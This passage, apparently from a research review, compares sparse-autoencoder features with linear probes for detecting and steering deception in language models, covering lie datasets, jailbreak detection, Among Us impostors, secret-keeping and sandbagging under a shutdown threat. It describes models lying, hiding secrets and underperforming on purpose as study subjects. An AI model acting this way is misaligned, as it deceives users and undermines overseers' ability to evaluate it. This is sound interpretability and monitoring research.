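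They tested the second kind of detector, a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features with the largest difference in average activity. They compared it with five methods that used raw activations: ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

With so many methods, one will do well on any given test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method with the best AUROC on separate validation data and reported only that method's test result. They did this once with the five raw-activation methods alone and once with the feature classifiers added. If features help, the second result should be better.

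With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, a feature classifier scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets. But adding feature classifiers to the candidates slightly lowered the average test AUROC, so some of those validation results must have been due to luck.

They then tried four harder conditions, in which they expected a small set of meaningful features to be less prone to overfitting.

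| Condition | What varied | Outcome for features |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Eight test sets with changes such as a new language | Worse than raw logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared a single feature classifier directly with raw logistic regression. All four conditions resemble those facing someone building a deception detector, who has few good examples of a rare behaviour, doubtful labels and no guarantee that new lies will resemble earlier ones.

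One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Kantamneni and colleagues also asked another language model, o1, to rank features by relevance and dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, far less than the shift had lowered it. Irrelevant features were therefore a smaller problem than relevant features that were too narrow.

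The study selects one method per dataset and never adds a probe's score to a feature classifier's score. It can therefore show that features rarely make the better detector, but not whether they contain information that the probe lacks.

### How a better baseline removed earlier wins

The negative result was surprising because Anthropic had reported a small advantage for features in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). Kantamneni and colleagues suggest the results differ because Anthropic used a single dataset, which may have been one of the few that favour features, and a weak raw-activation baseline.

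The weakness was in how Anthropic combined activations across tokens. Its feature classifier took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, which is called max-pooling. This suits features because a high maximum means that the feature's subject came up somewhere. Anthropic also max-pooled the raw activations, taking the highest value of each entry separately. But single entries of a raw activation usually have no meaning on their own. If two tokens have the activations (3, −2) and (−1, 4), max-pooling gives (3, 4), which isn't the model's activation at either token.

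Kantamneni and colleagues built a raw probe that learns which tokens to read:

score = α₁(v·h₁) + α₂(v·h₂) + … + α_T(v·h_T)

Here h₁ to h_T are the activations at the T tokens, and v is an ordinary probe direction. The weights α add up to 1, and each is proportional to exp(q·hₜ), where q is a second learned vector. So q determines how much each token counts when the probe scores the activations along v.

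| Features compared with raw activations | Datasets on which features win |
|---|---|
| Both at the last token | 2.2% |
| Features max-pooled, raw activations at the last token | 19.6% |
| Both free to use the last token or pooling | 8.7% |

More than half of the pooled features' wins disappeared once the raw probe also used the whole text. But the counts are small. The three percentages are consistent with 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper describes a sample of 60 for the pooling experiment.

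The researchers got a similar result when they used features to find errors in the data. A feature for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels of a standard grammar dataset, and a vote among three language models suggested that 25 percent of the labels were wrong. Raw logistic regression also found this kind of error. On the mislabelled sentences alone, the single feature was more accurate than the 128-feature classifier, which was much more accurate than the raw probe. A detector with many weights can learn wrong labels more easily than a single feature, which has only a threshold to adjust. The three detectors and the original labels were about equally accurate overall, so the single feature must have been less accurate than the others on correctly labelled sentences.

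### Harmful requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested classifiers built on sparse features in their 2025 study of harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests contained a jailbreak, a text designed to get past the model's refusals. The study also included harmless requests that quote harmful text, for example to ask how many words it contains. A detector that reacts to alarming words would wrongly flag these as harmful.

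They trained on 4,046 requests and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that the training set did not contain. The detectors differed sharply:

| Detector | Requests like the training data | New sources and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | Could not fit the training data | Much worse than the raw probe |
| About 20 features | Good | Distinctly worse than the raw probe |
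| Linear probe on raw activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |

The researchers had expected a probe with thousands of weights to do worse on new requests, since it has more opportunity to learn accidental differences between the datasets.

The original dictionaries were not trained on any responses written by the chat model. Training them further on chat data closed about half of the gap between the sparse classifiers and the raw probe, but only about a fifth of the gap for probes trained on reconstructed activations. Chat data may therefore have helped mainly by concentrating the relevant signal in fewer features, and less by recovering information that the autoencoder had discarded.

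Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues leave open why the features did badly. Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many concepts and the autoencoder is working as intended. Alternatively, the concept may exist but the autoencoder failed to learn it. They also acknowledge that the comparison is slightly biased, because they used features to find and remove formatting quirks in the data, such as prompts ending in brackets, which may have kept the raw probe from learning those quirks. After these results and similar ones from other groups, they gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but kept using them to explore unexplained model behaviour.

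A single feature can do much better when the dictionary contains the right concept. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that separates entities the model knows from ones it doesn't. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.814 (95 percent interval 0.731 to 0.898), and a logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.887 (0.823 to 0.941). Vicentino calls the two statistically indistinguishable, but the intervals are wide enough that a gap of 0.07 could easily be real.

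### Conditions under which features help

The best recent results for features come from OpenAI's *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025). Tillman and Mossing trained a dictionary of about 512,000 features on GPT-4o and fine-tuned it on chat conversations. They then built classifiers on the 1,000 most discriminative features, max-pooled over the text, to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews.

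The pooled features beat a raw probe on the last token for harassment, violence and wrong answers when there were enough labelled examples. They did worse on film reviews when data were scarce, probably because most of the signal is already in the last token and pooling adds noise from other tokens. For harassment, 10 features were enough to be competitive when training data were plentiful.

The advantage was less dependable on unfamiliar data. For both harassment and violence, the researchers trained classifiers on English and tested them on other languages, and trained them on one format and tested them on another. In two of these four cases, the feature classifier generalised worse than a raw-activation probe that was equally accurate on familiar data.

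Tillman and Mossing's raw probe used only the last token, and they did not test one that learns which tokens to weight. Kantamneni and colleagues found that features beat raw activations most often in this comparison, so part of the gain may come from using more tokens. Pooled features are still a reasonable choice under Tillman and Mossing's conditions, where a good dictionary is already trained, labels are plentiful and there is no computing power to spare at run time.

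When computing power is available, they recommend prompted probing instead. They append a question to the text, such as whether it contains violence, and train a probe on the model's raw activation just before it would answer. This method needed the fewest labelled examples and generalised best. Combining the added question with sparse features did not substantially improve the results further. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues apply the same principle when they add a follow-up question about deception.

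### Liars' Bench and seven kinds of probe

There is less direct evidence on deception. According to a summary in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, a version of the Apollo deception probe trained on sparse features did consistently, though only somewhat, worse than the original. Moustafa and colleagues give a much fuller comparison in *Beyond Liars' Bench*.

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published Liars' Bench itself in 2025. It contains lies and honest answers that open-weight models produced, and it varies both the reason for lying and what the lie is about. Moustafa and colleagues used four of its test sets:

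- In the convincing game, the model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In gender secret, a fine-tuned model knows the user's gender, has instructions to keep it secret, and denies knowing it.
- In harm-pressure choice, the model answers multiple-choice questions in a harmful context and picks an answer that contradicts its earlier belief.
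- In harm-pressure knowledge report, the model denies knowing how to do something hazardous that it does know how to do.

They trained on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a large set of synthetic conversations. Von Klinski and colleagues explain that the honest and dishonest versions of a response in DolusChat follow the same prompt, so a probe cannot succeed by recognising an instruction to lie.

Four of the seven probe types are variations on a linear probe: logistic regression, difference of means, a probe restricted to Bürger and colleagues' truth and polarity directions, and one that repeatedly fits a classifier, removes its direction and fits another. A fifth type adds products of pairs of activation entries, so it can draw curved boundaries. The follow-up probe reads the model's activation after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and a prefilled "No". The upper-bound probe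 also reads activations from the follow-up question, but it trains on half of the test set and is scored on the other half to estimate how well a probe could do with ideal training data.

For the sparse comparison, Moustafa and colleagues applied all seven types to layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, once to the raw activations and once to all 131,072 features of a Gemma Scope dictionary. This is the third kind of detector, with no selection of features and no use of autolabels. The AUROCs for logistic regression and the upper-bound probe were:

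| Test set | Logistic, raw | Logistic, features | Upper bound, raw | Upper bound, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gender secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Across all seven types and four test sets, features scored higher than raw activations in 6 comparisons, the same in 5 and lower in 17, mostly by a few hundredths. The paper includes no significance tests.

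In most of the comparisons where Moustafa and colleagues report nearly equal accuracy for sparse features and raw activations, neither detector works. Apart from the upper bounds and the convincing game, the AUROCs on raw activations lie between 0.35 and 0.58. Two detectors near chance (0.5) will have similar accuracy whatever they respond to. The upper bounds are better evidence, because they show that when a probe has suitable training data, the features retain nearly all of the signal it can find in the raw activations.

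The paper describes the harm-pressure setting as an exception in which features helped some probes. This is hard to see in the AUROCs. On harm-pressure choice, the largest gain is 0.01, and on the knowledge report all seven types scored lower with features. A few gains do appear in recall at the default threshold. The curved-boundary probe's recall on the knowledge report rose from 0.20 to 0.36, but its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so the features didn't make it better at ranking lies above honest answers. (The lower logistic result for features on the knowledge report doesn't mean less information, though, because reversing the signs of the scores would turn 0.35 and 0.31 into 0.65 and 0.69.)

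The choice of training data affected accuracy much more than the choice between features and raw activations. The follow-up and upper-bound probes read nearly the same activations but learn from different examples. Averaged over the four test sets, AUROC on raw activations rises from about 0.51 with DolusChat to 0.77 with data from the test set, and AUROC on features rises from 0.49 to 0.77. Switching from raw activations to features lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02, while training on DolusChat instead of data from the test set lowers it by more than 0.25. Detectors trained on lies the model did not produce itself may learn the wrong features, a hypothesis Anthropic also investigated.

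The kind of lie in the training data also matters, at least in Mistral Small 3.1 24B, where Moustafa and colleagues trained logistic probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions separately. At two thirds of the model's depth, training on fabrications worked best for the convincing game, and training on omissions worked best for both harm-pressure sets. For gender secret, leaving out DolusChat worked best. A mixture of all three kinds was not the best for any test set, but the Gemma comparison used this mixture. Depth also had a large effect. On harm-pressure choice, the logistic probe's AUROC was 0.64 at one fifth of the depth and 0.31 at two thirds.

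The paper also doesn't specify which model wrote the responses in the Gemma test. If another model wrote them, the probes would be measuring how Gemma represents another model's lies. That could explain why the upper bound on gender secret is 0.77 in Gemma but 1.00 in Mistral, though the gap has other possible causes.

### A small model and dictionaries that were not sparse

DeLeeuw's *nanochat-d32 Deception SAE Batch* reports a larger gap in a base model with 1.88 billion parameters. DeLeeuw sampled many completions of the same ambiguous scenarios, such as one about an accounting error, and had Gemini label them, which gave 650 deceptive and 677 honest completions. A linear probe on raw activations at layer 12 reached an AUROC of 0.923. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on deceptive and on honest completions, was 86.9 percent.

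DeLeeuw then trained classifiers on the features of three kinds of autoencoder. A gated autoencoder determines separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets activity levels below a learned threshold to zero, and a top-k autoencoder keeps only the 64 largest. The last two columns describe the dictionaries trained on both classes of completion.

| Input to the classifier | Balanced accuracy | Features active per token | Variance explained |
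|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation (2,048 entries) | 86.9% | | |
| Gated features | 83.4% | 4,025 | 99.81% |
| JumpReLU features | 82.7% | 2,461 | 99.81% |
| Top-k features | 65.8% | 64 | 99.63% |

DeLeeuw concludes that deception is spread over many features in a way that sparse decomposition cannot preserve. But the gated and JumpReLU dictionaries were not sparse, since they had more active features per token than the activation vector has entries. DeLeeuw acknowledges part of the problem in *nanochat-d32 Deception Behavioral SAEs*, a second page published under the username Solshine, which reports that the JumpReLU thresholds stayed at zero throughout training. DeLeeuw's *V4 Sandbagging SAEs* confirms that the earlier JumpReLU models worked as ordinary ReLU autoencoders.

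The top-k dictionary has a different fault. Only 73 of its 8,192 features were ever active during training, and every token used 64 of them. It therefore compressed each activation into nearly the same few dozen numbers, instead of choosing a few features from a large set to suit the token. Its accuracy shows what such compression loses, but is weak evidence about how a working sparse dictionary would perform. The result still shows that reconstruction figures can mislead, because the features explained 99.63 percent of the variance but lost most of the probe's advantage over guessing.

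Overfitting is a more plausible cause of the loss of about 4 points with the other two dictionaries, since the classifiers had 8,192 inputs and only 1,327 completions to learn from. Sparsity and poor reconstruction are unlikely causes.

DeLeeuw warns that the labels are also a problem in three of the nine scenarios, which assign the model a secret role, such as a werewolf, and count a completion as deceptive if it drifts from that role. DeLeeuw also argues that sampling from the same prompt prevents a probe from succeeding by recognising the prompt. This is true within one scenario, but not when scenarios are pooled. If 80 percent of the completions are deceptive in one scenario and 20 percent in another, recognising the scenario alone gives a balanced accuracy of 80 percent. DeLeeuw doesn't report accuracy within each scenario.

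According to the second page, 2 of 57 dictionaries beat the raw baseline, although the best of them reached only 84.5 percent. Both can be true if DeLeeuw compared each dictionary with the raw probe at its own layer. For a smaller model, *SmolLM2-135M Deception Behavioral SAEs* reports that 24 of 54 dictionaries beat the raw baseline and describes features as helping detection. There too, the best raw probe (about 69 percent) beat the best feature classifier (67.2 percent).

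### Where a gap can come from

The signal may be in the reconstruction error, as it mostly was for the reward-hacking probe on Qwen3-8B. Training one probe on the rebuilt activations and another on the error would show how much of the signal each contains. But a classifier on all the features may succeed where the probe on rebuilt activations fails, because its weights can be set separately. A probe with weight vector w is limited to giving each feature i the weight w·dᵢ, where dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction.

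Sparsity can also remove a signal, by setting weak activity to zero. Suppose researchers skip that step and use the encoder's values before the ReLU or top-k rule. A linear classifier on these values computes

u₁(e₁·h + a₁) + … + uₙ(eₙ·h + aₙ) + b = (u₁e₁ + … + uₙeₙ)·h + constant

which is an ordinary linear probe on h. Comparing the two versions at a single token therefore isolates the effect of setting values to zero. On film reviews, Tillman and Mossing found the version without zeroing competitive with their raw probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionaries with more active features per token made better classifiers, while the total number of features hardly mattered. They also compared eight autoencoder designs published between 2023 and 2024, and the slight improvement in the newer ones was not statistically significant.

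A dictionary may lack the relevant features if it was trained on text unlike the test data. DeepMind's results from training on chat data support this explanation for part of the gap between sparse features and raw activations on harmful requests. It could also apply to the Gemma comparison on Liars' Bench, because that dictionary was trained on the base model's activations.

### Why accuracy cannot settle whether the two coincide

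Two detectors can be equally accurate and respond to different things. Suppose a feature and a probe each have an AUROC of 0.90, with bell-shaped scores that are unrelated among lies and unrelated among honest answers. Their scores over the whole dataset would still have a correlation of 0.45, because both tend to be higher on lies. Adding the two scores would raise the AUROC to about 0.965. A gain like this would show that the detectors carry different information, so it would be worth testing them in combination as well as comparing their individual accuracy.

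High accuracy doesn't establish what a feature represents either. In Kantamneni and colleagues' data, a feature for strings of numbers identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUROC of 0.782. Another feature, which responded mainly to punctuation, separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop.

If a classifier on all features matches the accuracy of a probe on raw activations, that is even weaker evidence about the features labelled deception, because the classifier may give those features no weight. The classifier also has no single direction to compare with the probe's. Its sensitivity to the activation is the sum of uᵢeᵢ over the features active on that token, so it changes from token to token.

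A feature can have low overall accuracy and still be correct whenever it activates. The living-room feature, for example, was correct on English but did not activate on French. A hypothetical feature might activate on every lie about forged documents and on nothing else. If those lies make up 10 percent of all lies, the feature scores them above every honest answer and gives all other lies the same score as honest answers, so its AUROC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. It still catches 10 percent of lies with no false alarms, while a general detector with bell-shaped scores and an AUROC of 0.75 catches about 8.5 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

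## What changes when features or probe directions are steered

Even if a feature and a probe detect deception equally accurately, steering with them may affect the model differently. Researchers have mostly steered features in some models and probe directions in others, and the results depend heavily on what each study counts as a deceptive answer.

### Features that detect impostors but don't make them honest

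*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) had language models play a text version of the game it is named after. Five crewmates carry out tasks on a spaceship while two impostors try to kill them without getting caught. Players can call meetings, talk and vote to eject a suspect. The prompt explains the rules and the player's role but gives no examples of how to deceive, so impostors have to invent their own lies and diversions. GPT-4o-mini rated every step for lying and for deception. A true remark that directs suspicion towards someone else counts as deception but not as a lie.

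The researchers trained logistic regression probes at layer 20 of Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft. For one training set, DishonestQA, they took correct and incorrect answers to factual questions and added "Pretend you're honest" or "Pretend you're dishonest" to the system prompt. Another set, RepEng, comes from an earlier paper and uses a similar contrast. Without any training on the game, the RepEng probe detected deception with an AUROC of 0.996 and lying with an AUROC of 0.941. A separate analysis shows how its performance depends on the text included:

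| Text included | All actions | Speeches only |
|---|---|---|
| The action or speech alone | 0.653 | 0.984 |
| Plus the player's written reasoning | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Plus the current state of the game | 0.938 | 0.967 |
| Plus the system prompt | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last row is not very informative, because the system prompt tells the player whether it is an impostor. The 0.984 for speeches alone is more impressive, but it is unclear what the probe detects. If the model reads only the speech, as the paper's description suggests, the wording is the only evidence of who is speaking. The probe would then be detecting how impostors talk rather than a decision to lie that the model makes during the game. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also note that the deception ratings closely follow the impostor label and that the probes respond to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion".

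They selected the sparse features that differed most between honest and dishonest examples in DishonestQA, then tested how well each one separated impostors from crewmates in the game.

| Autolabel | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| Descriptions of deceptive or misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
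| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

Of the other five features, four scored exactly 0.500. A feature that is never active would get this score, because every impostor would tie with every crewmate. The feature at 0.182 would score 0.818 with its sign reversed. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may respond to analysing deception rather than practising it. That would make sense, because crewmates in this game spend their meetings discussing who might be lying.

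The researchers then steered Llama 3.3 70B with the top features, trying several strengths by hand. At low strengths the impostors played as before, and at high strengths their text broke down. In the one transcript they print, an impostor steered with the honesty feature writes "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY" and leaves several sentences unfinished, but it still plans to gain the other players' trust, as an ordinary impostor would. The paper gives no counts of lies before and after steering, so it is hard to tell whether a moderate strength had a small effect. DeLeeuw and colleagues also failed to stop a lie with this company's steering tool.

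The table doesn't show whether the honesty feature is more active in crewmates or in impostors, which affects how to interpret the steering. Turning the feature up might make an impostor more honest if crewmates activate it more, but it could have the opposite effect if impostors do, perhaps because they are thinking about how to seem trustworthy.

The probes and features also come from different models: the probes from Phi-4, and the features from the dictionary that Goodfire trained on Llama 3.3 70B. Phi-4's activations have 5,120 entries and Llama's have 8,192, so the cosine similarity between a probe and a feature from this study can't be computed. The AUROCs don't show which method is better either, because the two models represent the game differently. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso did not steer with the probe directions, so the failed feature steering doesn't show that steering with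 a probe direction would have worked.

### Two features for keeping a secret

Steering had a much clearer effect in a study of Qwen3-4B by Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate a computation instead of rebuilding an activation. Each layer of the model contains a block called an MLP, which processes one token at a time. If x is the block's input, the transcoder turns x into a few active features and uses them to predict the block's output:

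x → sparse features → approximately MLP(x)

Each feature reads from the block's input and writes to its output. This lets researchers trace how features in one layer contribute to features in later layers and draw the connections as an attribution graph.

Lim and colleagues gave the model a random string, told it that the string "needs to stay hidden", and then had the user ask for it. They counted a response as non-deceptive if it revealed the string and as deceptive if it didn't. This tests secrecy more than deception, because a model that openly says "I can't tell you that" has not misled anyone.

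They built graphs from these prompts and traced the features connected to words such as "hidden" and "confidential". They kept the 112 features that, when steered, changed whether the model revealed the string, then focused on the ten that appeared most often. Two of these, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", had by far the most connections leading to the others.

For positive steering, the researchers added five times a feature's current activity f, giving 6f. For negative steering, they subtracted the same amount, giving −4f. Negative steering therefore pushed the model in the opposite direction, to a level the feature can't reach by itself, rather than just removing the feature.

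| Features steered | Hidden string revealed after negative steering | Revealed string hidden after positive steering |
|---|---|---|
| The two central features | 100% | 17.3% |
| Average of 28 control pairs | 45.8% | 3.7% |

The first column is good evidence that the features affect secrecy. An incoherent model would be very unlikely to produce the right random string, so the steered model must still have been able to find and repeat it. The second column is weaker evidence, because gibberish would also count as hiding the string. When Lim and colleagues turned up all ten features together, the model stopped revealing the string on 21 percent of the prompts where it had revealed it before, but started revealing it on half of the prompts where it had kept it hidden. This suggests that the features together do not simply increase concealment.

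The controls are also limited. The 28 control pairs came from the other eight features in the top ten, all of which had already affected the answer during selection. Comparing against these pairs shows that the two central features have a stronger effect than other secrecy-related features, but not how often an unrelated feature would have the same effect at this strength. Lim and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, but ranking the chosen pair against only 28 control pairs could not give a p-value below about 0.03. They tested only one strength and used the same prompts to choose the ten features and to evaluate them.

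The result still helps interpret DeLeeuw and colleagues' game, where a secrecy feature was active during the lies and the features labelled deception mostly were not. Perhaps secrecy features are easier to find because instructions to keep something hidden are common in training text. But if the model no longer represented a word as confidential, it would answer an ordinary question normally, and it might not be more truthful in other situations. Lim and colleagues did not train a probe, so it is unknown whether steering along a deception probe's direction would also make the model reveal the string.

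### A label for when a feature is active

Steering a feature can have unexpected effects even when its label is accurate. The label describes text in which the feature is naturally active, but researchers usually steer at every token, including those where the feature would be inactive, and often at unusual strengths.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) labelled a feature in Qwen3-1.7B "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the feature caused these disclaimers, turning it up should produce more of them, or at least no fewer. They asked the model questions about its identity while adding different multiples of the feature's direction to its activations, which typically had a length of about 1,577.

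| Multiple added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Turning the feature up made disclaimers less common. At +500, the model instead described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". The label correctly describes when the feature is active in ordinary text, but not the effect of making the feature stronger than usual.

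Much of the text at +500 was repetitive, so the result could reflect the model starting to break down. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a clearer case in Gemma 2 2B, where the text stayed about as varied after steering. When they turned down a feature with a similar label, the share of responses with a disclaimer fell from 97.2 to 61.1 percent, and the share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 5.6 to 100 percent. Fewer disclaimers would be expected from the feature's label, but the change of voice would not.

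A deception feature could behave similarly. At its natural strength, it might be active when a character lies, but increasing it a lot might make the model write about melodramatic villains or betrayal. A researcher who tested only one strength could conclude that the feature causes lying or that it has nothing to do with lying, depending on the strength they chose.

It is unclear how common such cases are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen with a rule they had fixed in advance and found no further convincing case. However, the rule missed the disclaimer feature, and many of Qwen's responses had already become repetitive at the steering strengths that changed its style. The researchers also labelled features using their own prompts instead of a large collection of text, so a standard autolabelling procedure might have detected the second style.

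### Recovering an ability that the model hides

Sandbagging lets researchers score honesty more objectively, because they can check whether the model answers questions it is able to answer. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested both features and probe directions this way on Llama 3.3 70B. The forum post *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* describes the feature half of the experiment in more detail.

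The researchers asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Normally the model got 58.6 percent right. When the prompt warned that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent, and told it to get as many answers wrong as possible, its accuracy fell to 15.6 percent. They then measured how much of the 43-point loss each intervention recovered:

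recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

The 15 steered features came from Goodfire's dictionary and were chosen by their labels. Five related to sandbagging, deception or testing, five related to expertise and truthfulness, and five were meant to be unrelated. Each feature was steered at settings of −1, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.

| Intervention | Recovery | Accuracy implied |
|---|---|---|
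| "Random selection probability word problems", at −1 | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage", at −1 | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions (kaomoji)", at +0.5 | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Telling the model that it is deployed and won't be shut down | 83.3% | 51.4% |

The forum post concludes that the results were mixed, with the relevant features doing slightly better than the unrelated ones. The best single result came from the feature about probability problems, which the post lists as unrelated. Nguyen and colleagues summarise the results more favourably, saying that features about deception, testing or multiple-choice answering account for 12 of the 14 highest recovery rates. The emoticon feature takes two of the 14 places, so a count of 12 seems possible only if they moved the probability feature into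 the relevant group.

The forum post raises the possibility that steering merely added noise, and the implied accuracies fit this simpler explanation well. The questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25 percent right. A model scoring 15.6 percent is doing worse than chance, so it must be using information about the right answers to avoid some of them. Any edit that disrupted this process and made the model guess would appear to recover about 22 percent of its hidden ability. With 1,000 questions, even the best result of 26.9 percent is within the normal range for guessing.

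Steering with the probe directions recovered less than 5 percent. Nguyen and colleagues had trained these probes to distinguish tests from real use, so the probes targeted evaluation awareness, not deception. Each direction was a normalised difference of means. The probe they selected for later experiments came from layer 23, and the features came from layer 50.

These results don't establish that sparse features steer sandbagging better than probes do, because a setting of 1 in Goodfire's tool and 1 times a normalised probe vector are different quantities. If normalising means scaling the vector to length 1, the probe edit may have been tiny. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured typical activations of about 35 at layer 19, so adding a vector of length 1 would change the activation by only about 3 percent of its length. A larger probe edit might have had more effect,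 or might also have reduced the model to guessing.

### Five deception probes and three steering directions

The most detailed study of steering with deception probes is Bajwa and Poesio's *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). They trained five probes on Llama 3.1 8B, using the standard setup of true statements preceded by an honest or deceptive system prompt. Each probe computes a direction by either difference of means or logistic regression. Some use only the last token, others average over all tokens, and one logistic regression probe learns how much weight to give each token.

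The detection tests used two datasets. In AI Liar, the same answer is honest or deceptive depending on the situation described in the system prompt, while in Roleplaying the honest and deceptive answers differ. The steering experiments used three of the five directions and left out the last-token probes, because steering changes every token while those directions come from a single token.

| Probe | AUROC, AI Liar | AUROC, Roleplaying | Steering effect, AI Liar | Steering effect, Roleplaying |
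|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, all tokens | 0.992 | 0.654 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.974 | 0.706 | −0.09 | +0.04 |
| Logistic regression, learned weights | 0.989 | 0.657 | +0.01 | +0.21 |
| Difference of means, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | Not tested | Not tested |

The steering effects are for the largest positive strength. To measure them, Bajwa and Poesio showed the model an honest conversation and asked whether the assistant in it was being deceptive. They steered only the tokens of that conversation and recorded the model's preference for answering "yes":

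D = P(yes) − P(no)

The effect is the change in D divided by the normal gap between deceptive and honest conversations. An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing on average, and 1 means the model judged honest conversations as it normally judges deceptive ones. On the same kind of data as in training, the effect was +1.53 for the difference of means, +0.56 for the probe with learned weights, and +0.13 for ordinary logistic regression.

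The difference of means steers best by this measure, as *The Geometry of Truth* also found for truth. But the measure covers only whether the model detects deception in a conversation it reads. To test whether steering makes the model deceive, Bajwa and Poesio also had it write new answers while steered. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 24 answers at each setting on a scale from 1 (fully honest) to 10 (clearly deceptive).

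The ratings changed much less consistently. On AI Liar, the average rating was 2.12 without steering. At the largest positive strength, it was 2.92 with the difference of means and 3.54 with ordinary logistic regression. The logistic regression direction therefore produced the largest increase in rated deception, even though it moved the model's judgement the wrong way. The difference may be noise, because each setting had only 24 answers and nobody had checked the judge against human ratings. Still, the results show that the ranking of probe directions can depend on the measure used.

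Roleplaying gives a partial test of whether steering can reduce lying. Its scenarios give the character a reason to lie, and the model's own answers averaged 6.71 for deception without steering, so negative steering should make them more honest. Bajwa and Poesio describe all their steered examples as honest to begin with, but this applies only to the conversations the model reads. The lowest average, 5.58, came from ordinary logistic regression at the largest negative strength, where the coherence rating fell from 6.25 to 4.79. At the same strength, the difference of means raised the deception rating to 7.96 and cut coherence to 2.96. None of the three directions clearly suppressed lying while keeping the text coherent.

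Steering did change behaviour for a different concept, how serious a situation is. On data of the same kind as the training data, steering with the difference of means raised the judge's rating from 4.08 to 7.54, although coherence fell there too. The weak results for deception are therefore unlikely to come from a fault in the steering code.

The directions' different sizes might explain part of the ranking. Bajwa and Poesio set a strength of 1 so that it moves the average honest activation onto the average deceptive one. Only the difference of means, Δ, can do this literally. For another direction ŵ of length 1, the usual equivalent is to move far enough along ŵ to close the gap in the probe's score, which means adding

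(ŵ·Δ)ŵ

If θ is the angle between ŵ and Δ, this edit has length ‖Δ‖cos θ and covers only cos²θ of the distance along Δ. Mehrafarin and Konstas found a typical cosine of 0.3 between raw and corrected logistic regression weights in the same family of models. With that cosine, the edit would be 30 percent as long as the difference of means and would cover 9 percent of the distance. If Bajwa and Poesio used this rule, logistic regression may have steered weakly partly because its edit was much smaller.

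They computed the cosines between all five deception directions at layer 12 and treat values well below 1 as a sign of genuinely different directions. They chart these cosines but don't use them to explain the steering results. Each direction's cosine with the difference of means would indicate how much smaller its edit was. Applying the covariance correction to the logistic regression weights before steering would help show whether those probes had found a different concept.

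Bajwa and Poesio compare probe directions with one another in a single model, which the other steering studies don't do. They leave sparse features to future work, so their results don't show whether any of those directions acts like a deception feature.

### Controls for a claim about steering

To claim that a direction affects deception in particular, researchers need to compare steering along it with edits of the same size that should be unrelated to deception.

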